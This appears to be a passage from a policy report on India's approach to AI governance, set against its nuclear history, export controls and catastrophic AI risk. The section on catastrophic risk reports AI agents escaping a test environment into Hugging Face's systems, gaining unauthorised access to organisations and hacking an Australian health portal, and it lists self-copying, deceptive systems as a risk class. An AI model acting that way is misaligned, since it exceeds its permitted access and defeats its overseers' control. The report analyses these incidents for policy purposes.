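At the February 2026 summit, Modi called nuclear power the most powerful earlier example of a technology that has done both harm and good (Prime Minister's Office, *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). He was arguing that people must guide AI well, which has little to do with which countries may own it. He came closer to the "nuclear apartheid" argument when he criticised countries and companies that treat AI as a strategic asset and develop it in secret (The Indian Express, *PM Modi calls for openness, slams countries and firms developing AI 'confidentially'*, 2026). But he proposed open code and shared development as the remedy.

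According to Deccan Herald, Jaishankar said in October 2025 that AI governance must confront the temptation of a few nations to put their own interests above the collective good. His remark also resembles India's nuclear speeches, though he was talking about AI governance in general.

Officials became more specific in June 2026, after Washington barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, wanted a dependable supplier, saying "We can't have abrupt cut-offs" (*US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026)). Abhay Karandikar, a member of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, concluded that India must become self-reliant, according to Outlook Business' *US AI export controls wake-up call for India to be self-reliant*.

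The government has practical reasons to avoid the word "apartheid", though no official has stated them publicly. India is asking Washington for chips and models, it has benefited since 2008 from an exception to the nuclear rules it used to condemn, and there is no AI treaty for it to refuse.

Commentators have drawn the nuclear comparison more freely. Harsh Pant, a foreign policy scholar, likened AI to nuclear technology in the Cold War and wrote that India must help shape the rules or live under rules made by others (Pant, 2026, in *The Great AI Race*). A Pakistani magazine essay, *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), makes a similar complaint. It starts from President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share peaceful nuclear technology and asks whether the Global South will own AI or merely rent it.

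Americans use the comparison to argue for restrictions. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has likened selling AI chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Takshashila Institution (2026), a think tank in Bengaluru, quotes him and notes that countries like India are affected by the American debate but have no say in it.

### The case for building first

Bharat Karnad, a retired professor at the Centre for Policy Research in New Delhi, served on the advisory board that drafted India's nuclear doctrine after the 1998 tests. He opposed the 2008 deal and wants India to test again so that it has reliable hydrogen bombs. He thinks the major powers respect strength and that India's restraint has earned it very little.

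The history partly supports him. India asked for equal treatment for thirty years while the restrictions on it grew, and Washington offered a nuclear partnership only after India had tested openly. But Pakistan tested in the same month and got no such offer, so having weapons was not enough to secure one.

T.K. Arun, an economic journalist, applies a similar argument to AI in BasisPoint Insight's *Time to Launch Strategic AI Limitation Talks?* He thinks India needs cutting-edge models of its own to have a voice in any talks on limiting AI. He also points out that China cannot risk holding back while the US government allows American companies to go ahead. Kapoor and Zutshi cite India's nuclear programme as evidence that denial changed how the country reached its goal but did not stop it from getting there.

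The effect of denial depends on the technology. Takshashila Institution's *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (2026) compares cases from the nuclear, space, defence and computing sectors. It finds that denial works only when several countries jointly keep tight control of the supply chain, the target cannot easily adapt or build its own alternative, and no other supplier will step in. It also concludes that countries like India can turn denial into a long-term advantage.

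By these tests, denying India advanced chips would probably work for some years. A few companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands make the chips and the machines that produce them, and India cannot yet replace any of these companies. Denying India AI models would work less well, because Chinese companies release capable ones that anyone can download.

In *Holding Fable embargo as mirror*, published in The New Indian Express, public policy writer Aditya Sinha rejects the idea that sanctions are a gift. He grants that the embargo after the 1998 tests may have pushed India to develop some technology, but replies that "compulsion is not capacity". He argues that restrictions help only a country that is already building foundations such as reliable power, quick access to computing, patient investors and skilled people who stay. India spends less than 0.7 percent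 of its GDP on research and development, compared with 2.4 percent in China and nearly 5 percent in South Korea.

His historical example is weaker. He says Britain's Calico Acts of 1700 and 1721, which banned Indian cotton cloth, helped to deindustrialise India. But those laws took customers away from Indian producers, whereas export controls on chips keep a foreign product from Indian buyers. That can help local producers, as the Cray restrictions helped the makers of PARAM. PARAM's makers still had to import their processors, though, which supports his main point without the example.

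AI models age quickly, which is a bigger problem for the build-first argument. India could test in 1998, stop, and bargain from that position for years, because a bomb that worked in 1998 still deters. A model that matched the frontier in 2024 would give India little bargaining power in 2026. India would have to keep spending on frontier models as long as it wanted the influence.

That would cost far more than India spends now. The IndiaAI Mission gave Sarvam 4,096 GPUs to train the country's flagship model, about a fiftieth of what companies use for a frontier model, according to The Indian Express' *India is facing a tech crisis. But it can still catch up*. The article proposes a "compute tax", under which every data centre in India would reserve perhaps 25 percent of its capacity for a public pool. It predicts that multinational companies will resist, but argues that they have little bargaining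 power because communities elsewhere are increasingly hostile to data centres. The tax might get India a larger training run, but the pool would still consist mostly of American chips, and Washington could attach conditions to future shipments.

### Raja Mohan's case for early engagement

C. Raja Mohan, one of India's best-known foreign policy columnists, used the nuclear record to argue for working with the United States in a December 2023 Indian Express article, published just before India hosted the Global Partnership on AI summit. *GPAI Summit 2023* (2023), a page on the exam-preparation site PWOnlyIAS, gives the article's headline as "Why India cannot afford to repeat its nuclear weapons mistakes with AI".

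In that column he is glad that India has not brought its old disarmament idealism to AI. He says the constant calls to abolish nuclear weapons by a fixed date kept New Delhi from thinking clearly about what the weapons were for. Keeping the nuclear option open without using it did India great economic and technological harm. He wants India to build on its technology partnership with the United States and give private companies a larger role. He warns against looking for a special Indian path in technology, since physics is the same everywhere.

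One of his examples is India's missed chance to become a recognised nuclear power. M.K. Rasgotra, a former head of India's foreign service, recalled that President Kennedy sent a handwritten note in the early 1960s offering to help India build a bomb before China did. The story rests largely on Rasgotra's memory. If India had accepted and tested a bomb before the NPT's 1967 cut-off, the treaty would have recognised it as a nuclear power.

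Raja Mohan returned to the subject during the 2026 summit. In *Bhabha, Cold War, nuclear technology, 1955* (2026), he advises India to expand its own capability, deepen its partnerships with advanced economies and contribute practical experience to the debate on global rules. His model is Homi Bhabha, the physicist who founded India's nuclear programme and in 1955 presided over the first UN conference on peaceful atomic energy. In Raja Mohan's account, Bhabha argued there for giving developing countries access to advanced technology, understood that only countries with real capability can shape international rules, and used his Western contacts to get help from the United States, Canada, Britain and France.

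In this account, India misread the politics of nuclear technology after Nehru and Bhabha died in the mid-1960s, and by the mid-1970s it was isolated. Its civilian nuclear programme stagnated, while China and South Korea, which had started later, went on to export reactors.

Raja Mohan and Karnad both want India to be strong before it bargains, and both dislike the years of hesitation. They disagree about whether a powerful partner helps India become strong or keeps it dependent.

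Raja Mohan is persuasive about the harm isolation did to India, but less so about what caused it. India loudly criticised the nuclear order in the 1960s and still received foreign reactors and fuel. Suppliers turned against it only after it used a reactor from Canada for its 1974 test. If India draws its lesson from 1974, it should worry more about how it uses imported technology than about criticising international rules.

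But Bhabha got foreign help while keeping open a use that the suppliers opposed. According to The Wire's *Homi Bhabha, Jawaharlal Nehru and the Bomb*, he made sure that Indians learned to produce the reactor's fuel rods themselves, so that Canada would have no claim on the plutonium. In January 1958 Nehru said that India could build a bomb in three or four years but never would. Around the same time, Bhabha told his friend Patrick Blackett, a British physicist, that he hoped to develop nuclear weapons. His approach served India's independence, but it also helped lead to the break that Raja Mohan regrets. This history gives American officials a reason to put conditions on what they sell.

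China and South Korea are awkward comparisons too. China was a recognised nuclear power, a status India could not have gained after 1967. South Korea gave up its weapons programme under American pressure and joined the NPT in 1975, and India would have had to give up the bomb to follow it. Russia also sells more reactors abroad than either country.

The events of June 2026 gave opponents of his advice their best evidence. Two weeks before the American order, India had reportedly obtained access to a Mythos-class model for defending critical computer systems, after sustained lobbying. The order cut off both India and the European Union's cybersecurity agency (The Indian Express' *Anthropic blackout*). The article concludes that no diplomatic arrangement can fully offset India's dependence, but it also argues against trying to build everything at home. It recommends that India identify which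 foreign suppliers it could not safely lose.

Raja Mohan's side can answer that Washington lifted the curbs within three weeks, on 1 July, whereas the nuclear restrictions on India lasted more than three decades. American officials also told India they would not cut off its access, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*. But a verbal assurance is less binding than the Tarapur fuel contract, and an American law overrode even that contract.

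### How far the comparison holds

McNamara argues in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that comparisons between AI and nuclear arms control are often too selective. He thinks a wider look at arms control turns up both useful and irrelevant parallels. India's complaint was that the NPT was unequal, so the comparison depends on whether AI restrictions share the features that made it unequal.

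The clearest difference is the NPT's cutoff date. Nothing India has done since 1967 can change its status under the treaty, whereas a developer can cross a compute threshold in any year. If the law requires safety tests above the threshold, an Indian company can pass them and go ahead. India may still be unable to pay for a training run that large, but money and time can reduce that kind of inequality.

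The materials differ as well. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are hard to make, and inspectors can weigh them. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one weapon. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. At two bytes per number, Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model takes up about 210 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and anyone with the file can copy it.

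Export controls on software have failed before. Sinha recounts that in 1995 MIT Press published the source code of PGP, an encryption program, as a book of some 900 pages. Exporting the program without a licence was a crime, but the book was protected speech, and a reader abroad could retype the code. The controls had collapsed by about 2000. Sinha therefore wants India to stay close to open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and no government can recall.

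The same isn't true of the leading American models, which customers use over the internet without receiving the weights. India could store uranium after it arrived at Tarapur, and it made lifetime fuel reserves part of its 2006 plan. A user of a hosted model has nothing to store, so losing access is more abrupt than losing a fuel supplier. The closest equivalent to a fuel reserve would be a copy of the weights held in India, perhaps sealed until access was cut off. American companies would probably resist this because the weights are their most valuable asset.

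Chips are the better equivalent of nuclear material. Researchers worldwide have the basic knowledge behind AI, as Shaastra, a magazine published by IIT Madras, explains, but frontier work also needs capital, engineering expertise and computing infrastructure. Regulators can count chips and track large shipments. Nuclear controls are therefore a fairly good comparison for limiting who can build a frontier model, but a poor one for stopping people from using a model whose weights are already public.

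Nuclear arsenals belong to governments, while private companies own the leading AI models. In principle this should help India, because companies want foreign customers. But Kapoor and Zutshi point out that Anthropic has to obey the American government, and that being its second-largest market gives India no control. The June order showed how quickly Washington can bring a private product under national control. Companies can still lobby their own governments to restore sales, which may be one reason AI cut-offs could be shorter than nuclear ones.

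Private ownership also makes it harder to know who should make the promises in an AI treaty. In the NPT, the five nuclear powers could make commitments about their own arsenals. In an AI treaty, governments would be promising to control companies that can move staff, rent computers abroad and change owners.

Under the NPT, the nuclear powers at least promised non-nuclear members peaceful nuclear technology and negotiations on disarmament, though India thought they kept the second promise poorly. Countries under AI export controls have received no comparable promises. The United States has no duty to supply the countries it restricts or to negotiate about shrinking its lead. In this respect, India's complaint would be stronger against AI controls than it was against the NPT.

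It is less clear what a promise of AI disarmament would contain. Inspectors can watch a government dismantle a warhead, but a company could delete its largest model in front of them and keep a copy elsewhere. A promise to stop new training runs would be easier to check, because large runs need so many chips and so much electricity.

Finally, a country can give up nuclear weapons and still run nuclear power stations, but the same AI model may help both a doctor and a hacker, so it is harder to restrict the dangerous uses of AI without restricting the useful ones. Raja Mohan also writes that nuclear power never delivered the cheap electricity people expected, whereas AI could transform whole economies. If he is right, India would lose more from exclusion now than it lost after 1974.

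### Three designs for a limit

The four arrangements below divide countries in different ways. The NPT is there as the standard of comparison.

| Rule | Who may have more than the others | How India could join them | Closest nuclear or chemical precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Five states that tested before 1967 | Only by an amendment that all five accept | |
| Country-tier licence | The licensing country and the allies it names | By persuading the licensing government | Nuclear export rules and India's 2008 exception |
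| Universal compute cap | Nobody, if it covers existing models too | There is no favoured group | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Leaders keep what they have | Developers that trained large models before the cut-off | Only if the rule changes | NPT |

The American chip rule of January 2025 used a licensing system that sorted countries into tiers by name. It put no curbs on 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, and placed India lower, according to Outlook Business' *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India's AI Mission?* This division differs from the NPT's, which classes Japan and South Korea as non-nuclear states. It is almost exactly the division Jaswant Singh drew in 1998 between protected allies and everyone else.

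Tiers do not have the NPT's permanence, since the government that issues the licences can move a country up or down. The chance to move up makes tiers well suited to Raja Mohan's advice and to the kind of bargain India made in 2008. But a country's access can also be withdrawn. At a G7 meeting in 2026, American officials reportedly proposed reserving frontier models for "trusted partners". *Don't bet on an AI trickle-down*, in The Indian Express, describes this access as a privilege that Washington can revoke at will. India might well rise to the top tier, but the rule would remain unequal for the countries below it.

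A universal compute cap would forbid anyone to train a model above a certain size. If it also required companies to withdraw existing models above that size, it would resemble the Chemical Weapons Convention, which India accepted. A cap at 10^25 operations would immediately restrict the leading American and Chinese developers, but not India's Sarvam, whose largest model is well below it.

India could still raise its 1996 objection to the test ban, that an equal rule favours those who have already gathered the data. A cap on training would favour companies with years of experiments, better data and more experienced engineers, because they would get more out of each permitted operation. A compute cap would also be as unequal as the NPT's safeguards if inspectors could enter data centres in India but not in Texas.

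The design that lets leaders keep what they have is the closest to the NPT, because it gives lasting rights to those who had the technology before a certain date. But two versions of this design would treat India very differently. In one, existing large models stay in use and nobody trains another, which is close to the freeze that Trivedi proposed for nuclear weapons in 1967. In the other, the leaders may also keep training new models while newcomers may not, as under the NPT.

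Under a true freeze, the gap might close with time. Suppose a company trained a model with 10^27 operations before the cut-off, and everyone is now limited to 10^25. The company has a hundredfold advantage. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every year, the time for a newcomer to match the old model is

log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 years

A country's status under the NPT does not improve with time in this way.

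The estimate assumes that leaders gain little from the models they keep, which may be wrong. The article on trickle-down argues that AI's outputs are fed back as inputs, so the leader's advantage compounds. A company could use its old, larger model to write training data and run experiments for new models under the cap, so the company would improve along with the newcomer. A freeze would then have to restrict what leaders do with their largest models, or require them to share the benefits. If leaders could also keep training, the newcomer might never catch up, and India would face the same two permanent classes it rejected in 1968.

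## How Indian officials and strategists see catastrophic AI risk

A freeze on training frontier AI models became a practical question in September 2026, when the heads of leading American AI companies called for slower progress. They feared AI systems that escape human control, or that help someone shut down a power grid or make a biological weapon. People call the worst of these risks existential because they could end humanity or permanently take away its control over its future.

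Indian officials have not dismissed catastrophic AI risks, but the IT ministry has treated them mainly as a matter for the companies that build frontier models. Many Indian analysts think the country has more to lose from adopting AI slowly than from such risks. A smaller group with links to the security establishment argues that loss of control over AI and its misuse by terrorists threaten India directly.

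### The calls to pace the frontier

The calls followed several incidents involving AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases where its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations, according to Mithun MK's *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (2026). OpenAI agents also attacked RubyGems, a public software library, two months before the Hugging Face break-in. Another OpenAI model hacked an Australian government health data portal during internal training, according to CNA's *‘Neither feasible nor desirable’*.

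Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in September that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can catch up. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. The Trump administration opposed a halt, arguing that it could give China an edge.

Indian commentators were not sure how far to trust the executives. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, acknowledged that the executives might have selfish reasons for their warnings, but cautioned that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. *AI ambition needs guardrails*, in the Financial Express, noted that the same companies were still raising money and releasing products, and that coordinated pacing would let them work on safety without giving up business. These commercial interests are a good reason to examine the terms the companies propose, but not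 to doubt the incidents, which embarrassed the companies that disclosed them.

### "Not at the frontier"

MeitY responded on 21 September through unnamed ministry sources who spoke to the Press Trust of India. Asked whether India was considering slowing down, they said that India was "not at the frontier end of it" and so had no reason to pause its research, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). They said the trouble came from frontier models, which India had never mainly set out to build. They added that the government was concerned about safety and was already tightening incident-reporting rules.

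The ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, had said much the same on the record three days earlier. He told a semiconductor conference that the existential threat from AI "is something that people recognise" and associated it with the frontier labs, according to Business Today's *AI’s existential risk is real, but India must harness its productivity gains*. He then discussed what AI could do for manufacturing, healthcare and government.

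The ministry's position is a reasonable answer to the question the reporters asked. Sarvam's largest model is far below the European Union's compute threshold, so a pause in Bengaluru would do very little to make the world safer. But the sources did not say whether American and Chinese companies should pause. India's need for American technology gave it a reason to avoid that question, though no official has said so.

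The position also depends on India staying behind. In November, Krishnan said the government was supporting Sarvam as it worked towards a trillion-parameter model, according to Aryan (2026), in *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission*. Sarvam's current model uses about a tenth of its parameters for each token. If the new one did the same, and Sarvam trained it on the same 12 trillion tokens, the compute formula gives

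6 × 10^11 × (1.2 × 10^13) ≈ 7 × 10^24 operations

That is ten times the current model's total and just under the European threshold. Sarvam would still be well behind the leading companies, but an Indian model that is two years behind may have, in 2028, the capabilities that worry people in foreign models in 2026.

Indian companies can also offer powerful models without training them. In November, Sarvam announced a service that offers several open models from other developers, including China's DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. Krishnan was defending this service when he mentioned the trillion-parameter model. Someone who misused one of these models through Sarvam would be using computers that an Indian company controls, and whether to monitor or block that person would be an Indian decision.

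### The danger of too little AI

Ravi Venkatesan, who founded the Institute for Human Flourishing, an Indian research body, told CNA that for most of India's workforce "the risk is too little diffusion, not too much", meaning the spread of AI through ordinary work. He expects informal and small businesses to lose the most if India holds back. Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India said that the countries and companies building the most powerful models had largely shaped the debate about slowing AI development. She thinks the more relevant question for India and much of the Global South is how to use AI in farming, schools and public services, where adoption is still uneven.

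India's technology industry has a more immediate reason to hurry. Achyuta Ghosh of HFS Research, an advisory firm, told CNA that foreign clients already expect faster work at lower cost. If Indian firms fall behind, clients can move the work to competitors or do it themselves with AI. The industry earned about $315 billion in the 2026 financial year. Foreign companies' in-house centres in India employ 2.36 million people, though the industry's revenue figure may already include these centres.

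These are good arguments against India slowing down alone, but not against slowing frontier development. Amodei asked companies to improve their best models more slowly, and Indian farmers and shopkeepers could keep adopting existing models in the meantime. Ghosh's point about competition would also be much weaker if every competitor had to work with the same models for longer. Indian firms import frontier models and would have to wait longer for better tools, but that loss is much smaller than the loss from not using AI at all, which Venkatesan was describing.

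Some analysts who favour fast adoption also warned of its dangers. Ghosh described the Indian technology industry's large intake of graduates as "in effect, a national skilling system", because people learned the trade through routine testing and coding that AI can now do. India's Chief Economic Adviser, Anantha Nageswaran, gave a similar warning in October. Each firm saves money by hiring fewer juniors, but together they "dry up the pipeline of future experts", he said, according to Mint's *CEA Anantha Nageswaran’s 5 AI warnings*. He cited a study in which the share of junior workers had fallen in 23 of the 31 countries with usable data. He concluded that companies could run short of people skilled enough to check what AI produces, which bears on safety.

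Jaspreet Bindra, who runs an AI training firm, proposed letting general adoption continue but slowing AI in hiring, credit, welfare, healthcare and workplace surveillance, where a mistake can permanently harm someone. This would protect people from bad decisions by AI systems in India, but not from an AI agent that breaks in from outside.

### The national security case

*India's AI Gambit* makes the fullest Indian argument for taking catastrophic risk seriously. Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty (2026) wrote it for the Strategic Foresight Group, a Mumbai think tank, and it came out in January 2026, before most of these incidents. Another think tank, NatStrat, hosts the paper, and its convenor, Pankaj Saran, a former deputy national security adviser, wrote the foreword.

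Saran proposed that the National Security Council Secretariat, the staff of the prime minister's main security body, study how advanced AI may affect India's sovereignty and security. He also suggested, more tentatively, national security impact reports on advanced AI built in or imported into India. He thinks India "can legitimately demand responsible behaviour" from the leading AI developers because it supplies them with customers, talent and data. He coupled this demand for safety with a call for a level playing field between countries.

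Waslekar and colleagues begin with terrorism. Groups that attack India have usually had to smuggle people and weapons across a border, but an AI model that could guide someone through making a pathogen or a chemical weapon would let them do the work inside the country. India's crowded cities, limited rural health services and porous borders would then help a disease spread. They also fear that superintelligent systems could emerge without global safeguards, leaving India caught between the United States and China with no influence over rules that affect its survival. They think prevention is the only remedy, because India could do nothing about an uncontrollable system once it existed.

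They sort AI risks into three classes, and leave the final version to the National Security Council:

| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Totally unacceptable | Systems able to manipulate cyber security on a large scale; help users make chemical or biological weapons; deceive, copy themselves and act outside human control; manipulate people on a large scale |
| Systemic | Systems that violate constitutional principles of equality, undermine infrastructure or abuse human rights |
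| Operational | Deepfakes, fraud, crime and other risks that ministries have already identified |

A new unit inside the National Security Council would watch for extreme threats and run exercises on AI-enabled bioweapons, cyberattacks and military escalation. Every model, Indian or foreign, would need a risk classification and a security report.

The exercises are a sensible idea, because they would cost little and show which ministry had to act in an emergency. The compulsory reports are less practical. Without a minimum size or capability, the rule would apply to thousands of small models, and Indian developers can download foreign models, which don't pass through customs.

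The top class has a bigger problem, because it sorts systems by what they can do. A model that can find weaknesses in the world's software is useful both to attackers and to the people who repair that software. India later lobbied for such a model, Anthropic's Mythos, which the proposal, read literally, would class as totally unacceptable.

The evidence on weapons is also thin. The authors refer to "recent experiments in the West" without naming one, and they do not estimate how much a terrorist group would gain or what obstacles would remain in the laboratory. They argue for preparing mainly because the possible harm is so large. They quote a business leader who said India should be ready even if artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work) had only a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2030.

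The paper includes academics and practitioners who disagree with its argument. The AI ethics researcher Sundaraparipurnan Narayanan said that the existential framing "will never be central to India's discourse", and listed biased data, misuse of surveillance and fragile supply chains as the country's real problems. Mitesh Khapra, who leads a language AI group at IIT Madras, said that people sometimes worry too much, but he was speaking of bias and cultural threats. The paper doesn't give the number of people interviewed or the questions they were asked, so these remarks show that some Indian researchers hold the sceptical view, but not how common it is.

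Srinivasa Chakravarthy, a neuroscientist at IIT Madras, compared AI with nuclear energy, which posed an existential threat when scientists discovered it and still does. "But we are still there, too!" he said, concluding that safety depends on the culture of the people who use a technology. Survival so far is weak evidence that the danger was small. Waslekar's earlier essay, *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn’t* (2025), describes how a Soviet satellite reported five nonexistent American missiles in 1983, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided on his own that it was a false alarm.

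Waslekar worries that AI will leave less room for such judgments. He says people now have 10 to 15 minutes to respond to a missile warning, and expects them to have five to seven by 2030, with AI recommending what to do. He wants the major powers to make a treaty about this. He estimates that AI warning systems might be wrong about 5 percent of the time, falling to 1 or 2 percent, but gives no source for those numbers, and people would still have to make several decisions before a false alarm led to war. His point about time is more persuasive, especially for India and Pakistan, whose missiles could reach each other's cities within minutes.

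### The test of Mythos

Catastrophic AI risk also affects countries that don't build frontier models, so India had work to do when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. The company said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, and could also exploit such weaknesses. Outlook Business' *Sitharaman Flags 'Mythos' AI Cyber Threat, Directs Banks to Boost Defences* reports that Anthropic gave early access to selected technology companies instead of releasing the model publicly.

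The Indian government reacted within weeks. On 23 April the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met the heads of India's commercial banks, the IT minister, Vaishnaw, and officials from the central bank and CERT-In, the government's cyber emergency team. She called the threat from the latest models unprecedented and told the banks to strengthen their systems and share warnings in real time, according to Mint's *FM Nirmala Sitharaman asks banks to bolster cyber defences*. The next day Sitharaman said that little was known about Mythos and that MeitY, the IT ministry, was asking companies and other governments what to expect, according to Financial Express' *Banks to identify investments needed to counter Mythos threat*. She wanted a coordinated global response.

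India may be more exposed than some countries that build frontier AI. Its banks rely on interlinked public digital systems, and experts cited by Financial Express warned that an AI able to find weaknesses across them could do more serious damage. In June a deputy governor of the central bank said the bank was fully equipped to handle such threats (Free Press Journal's *RBI Says It is Prepared for Cybersecurity Threats from Mythos AI*), but no such attack had yet tested the claim.

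A week after the bank meeting, the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said that a model able to find and exploit software flaws could strengthen banks, hospitals and the power grid or, in the wrong hands, destroy them. He compared it to Bhasmasur, a demon in Hindu mythology who received a boon from the god Shiva and then turned it against him, according to NDTV's *Rajnath Singh Compares AI To 'Bhasmasur'*. In the same speech he praised AI for making Indian missiles more precise. He was concerned about who holds the technology and did not suggest that India should want less of it.

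Ajit Doval, the national security adviser, told his BRICS counterparts in 2023 that AI and other new technologies would make cyber risks exponentially more serious (ETV Bharat's *NSA Doval calls for collective efforts to deal with cyber security challenges*). In June 2026 he told them that new security threats had "transcended national borders", and named cyber threats and disruptive technologies among his concerns (India Today NE's *'Non-traditional threats have transcended borders'*).

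By November, the Home Ministry's cybercrime centre had warned banks that criminals were already using AI agents to break into financial systems, take money and erase the evidence, according to Ranjan (2026) in *MHA’s I4C warns banks, fintech firms of AI-powered cyberattacks and machine-speed fraud*.

Cyberattacks that use frontier AI are therefore India's problem even if India does not build the models, and its own ministers had rejected the opposite view five months before the MeitY statement. Free Press Journal's *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents* quotes Prashant Mali, a lawyer in Mumbai, as saying that India may not build a frontier model but "can certainly become the victim of one".

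Australia, like India, has no frontier developer. The model that entered Australia's health portal was still in training, so the harm did not depend on anyone there buying or using it. India could refuse every foreign model and still face the same risk. But the known incidents of 2026 were break-ins that fell far short of a catastrophe. They are good evidence that agents can cross borders without permission, but weaker evidence that one could escape control permanently.

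### Whether Indian restraint would change anything

Venkatesan's main reply to calls for a slowdown is that "domestic restraint would not stop global firms deploying AI to Indian customers" and would only keep Indian firms and workers from the gains. This is hard to dispute as long as India trains models far below the frontier. But India could take the danger seriously in other ways, such as defending itself, setting conditions on what foreign companies sell there, or asking those at the frontier to slow down.

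Pratyush Kumar, a co-founder of Sarvam, said in September that AI "is a weapon system now" and that India needs its own "defence layer", which he sees as a reason to accelerate AI development (Free Press Journal's *India Needs Strong AI Defence Capabilities Amid Rising Risks*). He has a commercial interest in this argument, since Sarvam has named cybersecurity as an area for its future models. Jaswant Singh argued similarly in 1998 that a country facing other countries' weapons needs its own. The argument is stronger for AI in one respect, because finding and repairing flaws in Indian software threatens nobody. But Sarvam's best model is still far behind the leading American ones, and a defender with much weaker tools may miss flaws that an attacker finds.

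So good defence will probably require foreign models for some years, a dependence that Indian strategists dislike. In November the government was considering asking sectors such as defence and aerospace to avoid foreign frontier systems, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). That could keep sensitive data away from foreign companies and protect those sectors from suddenly losing access, but it could also leave them with weaker tools.

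Waslekar and colleagues have more faith in conditions on sales. They count 900 million Indian customers and recommend strict entry barriers for models with even a remote risk of escaping control. One of their precedents is India's 2023 plan to license imports of laptops and servers, after which Apple, Dell and Lenovo sped up local assembly. But India replaced the licences with a lighter system before they took effect, after foreign companies and Washington objected. The case also concerned where companies assemble their products. Market power could give India some control over what AI Indians use, but much less over what companies develop, because a company that faced a strict Indian rule could keep its newest model out of India and continue training it in America, where the agents broke out.

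India missed a diplomatic opportunity when it hosted the BRICS summit in September, just as the American companies were asking for a slowdown. The leaders' declaration recognised the risks of AI and called for access, safety and cooperation, but set no restraint on frontier development. Mithun MK argued that India should have pressed for a temporary and verifiable pause. Under his proposal, independent evaluators would work inside the companies, and governments would agree on levels of capability that trigger more testing or a halt. He insisted that American and Chinese companies must not use a pause to preserve their lead. *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), a Business Standard column whose title invokes the Indian ideal of non-violence, also said that India "cannot be a bystander to superintelligence".

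Mithun MK's condition is close to what V.C. Trivedi asked of the nuclear powers in 1967, and it may be easier to meet for AI. A pause only for models above a high threshold would let Indian developers continue, so the gap would probably narrow. An Indian appeal might still have failed, since Washington opposed a halt and Chinese companies did not want to stop while American ones continued. But Venkatesan's reply does not apply to such an appeal, because asking others to slow down would not have required Indian firms to give up anything they were building.

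### The change of tone in October

Officials changed their tone in the weeks after the MeitY statement. Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, cited the Hugging Face break-in in an interview on 21 October and said that AI agents "if left on their own, can do more harm". NDTV's *India To Bring New AI Law?* reports that he referred to CERT-In's advice that a person should approve an agent's critical actions.

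Two days later Vaishnaw said the risks of AI had "crossed a threshold" and that India should have an AI law, although his ministry had long preferred to rely on existing laws. He wanted people to keep control of AI agents and models, with "some equivalent of stopping things if they go out of control" (Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*). He did not explain how that would work or who would decide to use it. In September he had said AI safety was harder to imagine than nuclear safety because nuclear technology is physical.

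Vaishnaw also said that any rules must be globally aligned, and he offered the nuclear industry as the model because countries had agreed on principles for it. The example is surprising from an Indian minister, given India's objections to the principles for nuclear weapons, but it fits civil reactor safety much better. In 2005 India ratified the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which places the same duties on all its members and relies on review by other governments instead of penalties.

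He expected India to join the AI talks as one of the "top three or top four AI ecosystems in the world". A month earlier, his ministry's sources had said that India was too far from the frontier to need a pause. Both claims can be true, because a country may have many users and engineers without building the most powerful models. But India's size is a reason to include it in the talks, while its distance from the frontier is a reason to ask little of it.

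The government's priorities had changed less than its language. On 6 November Vaishnaw repeated that India aimed to become the world's AI application capital, according to Rediff's *Union Minister Vaishnaw* (2026). Later that month, officials described a plan based on support for AI development, fixes to existing laws, liability for harm and standards for testing, according to NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute*. Testing might catch a dangerous model before its release, but the plan as they described it included no way to stop one that had gone out of control. On 24 November the consultation paper was still being vetted internally. Other ministries and then the public had yet to comment on it before anyone drafted a bill.

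## Has access to AI been rationed by country? The 2025 chip rule and the 2026 model order

By late 2026 the United States had twice restricted what foreigners could get from American companies, while Indian ministers were still deciding how anyone in India might stop a dangerous AI model. The United States published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, which sorted countries by how many AI chips they could buy, but dropped it before companies had to comply with most of it. In June 2026 it barred all foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, an order that ended in less than three weeks.

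The 2025 chip rule and the 2026 model order were both export controls, which the United States imposes under its own law, so India had no agreement to sign or refuse. They are therefore good evidence on whether access to AI depends on nationality, but only indirect evidence on how India would respond to a treaty.

### How the chip rule sorted countries

*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) is the official text of the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, published it five days before President Joe Biden left office. Sellers would need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any foreign country, with exceptions that depended mostly on where the buyer had its headquarters.

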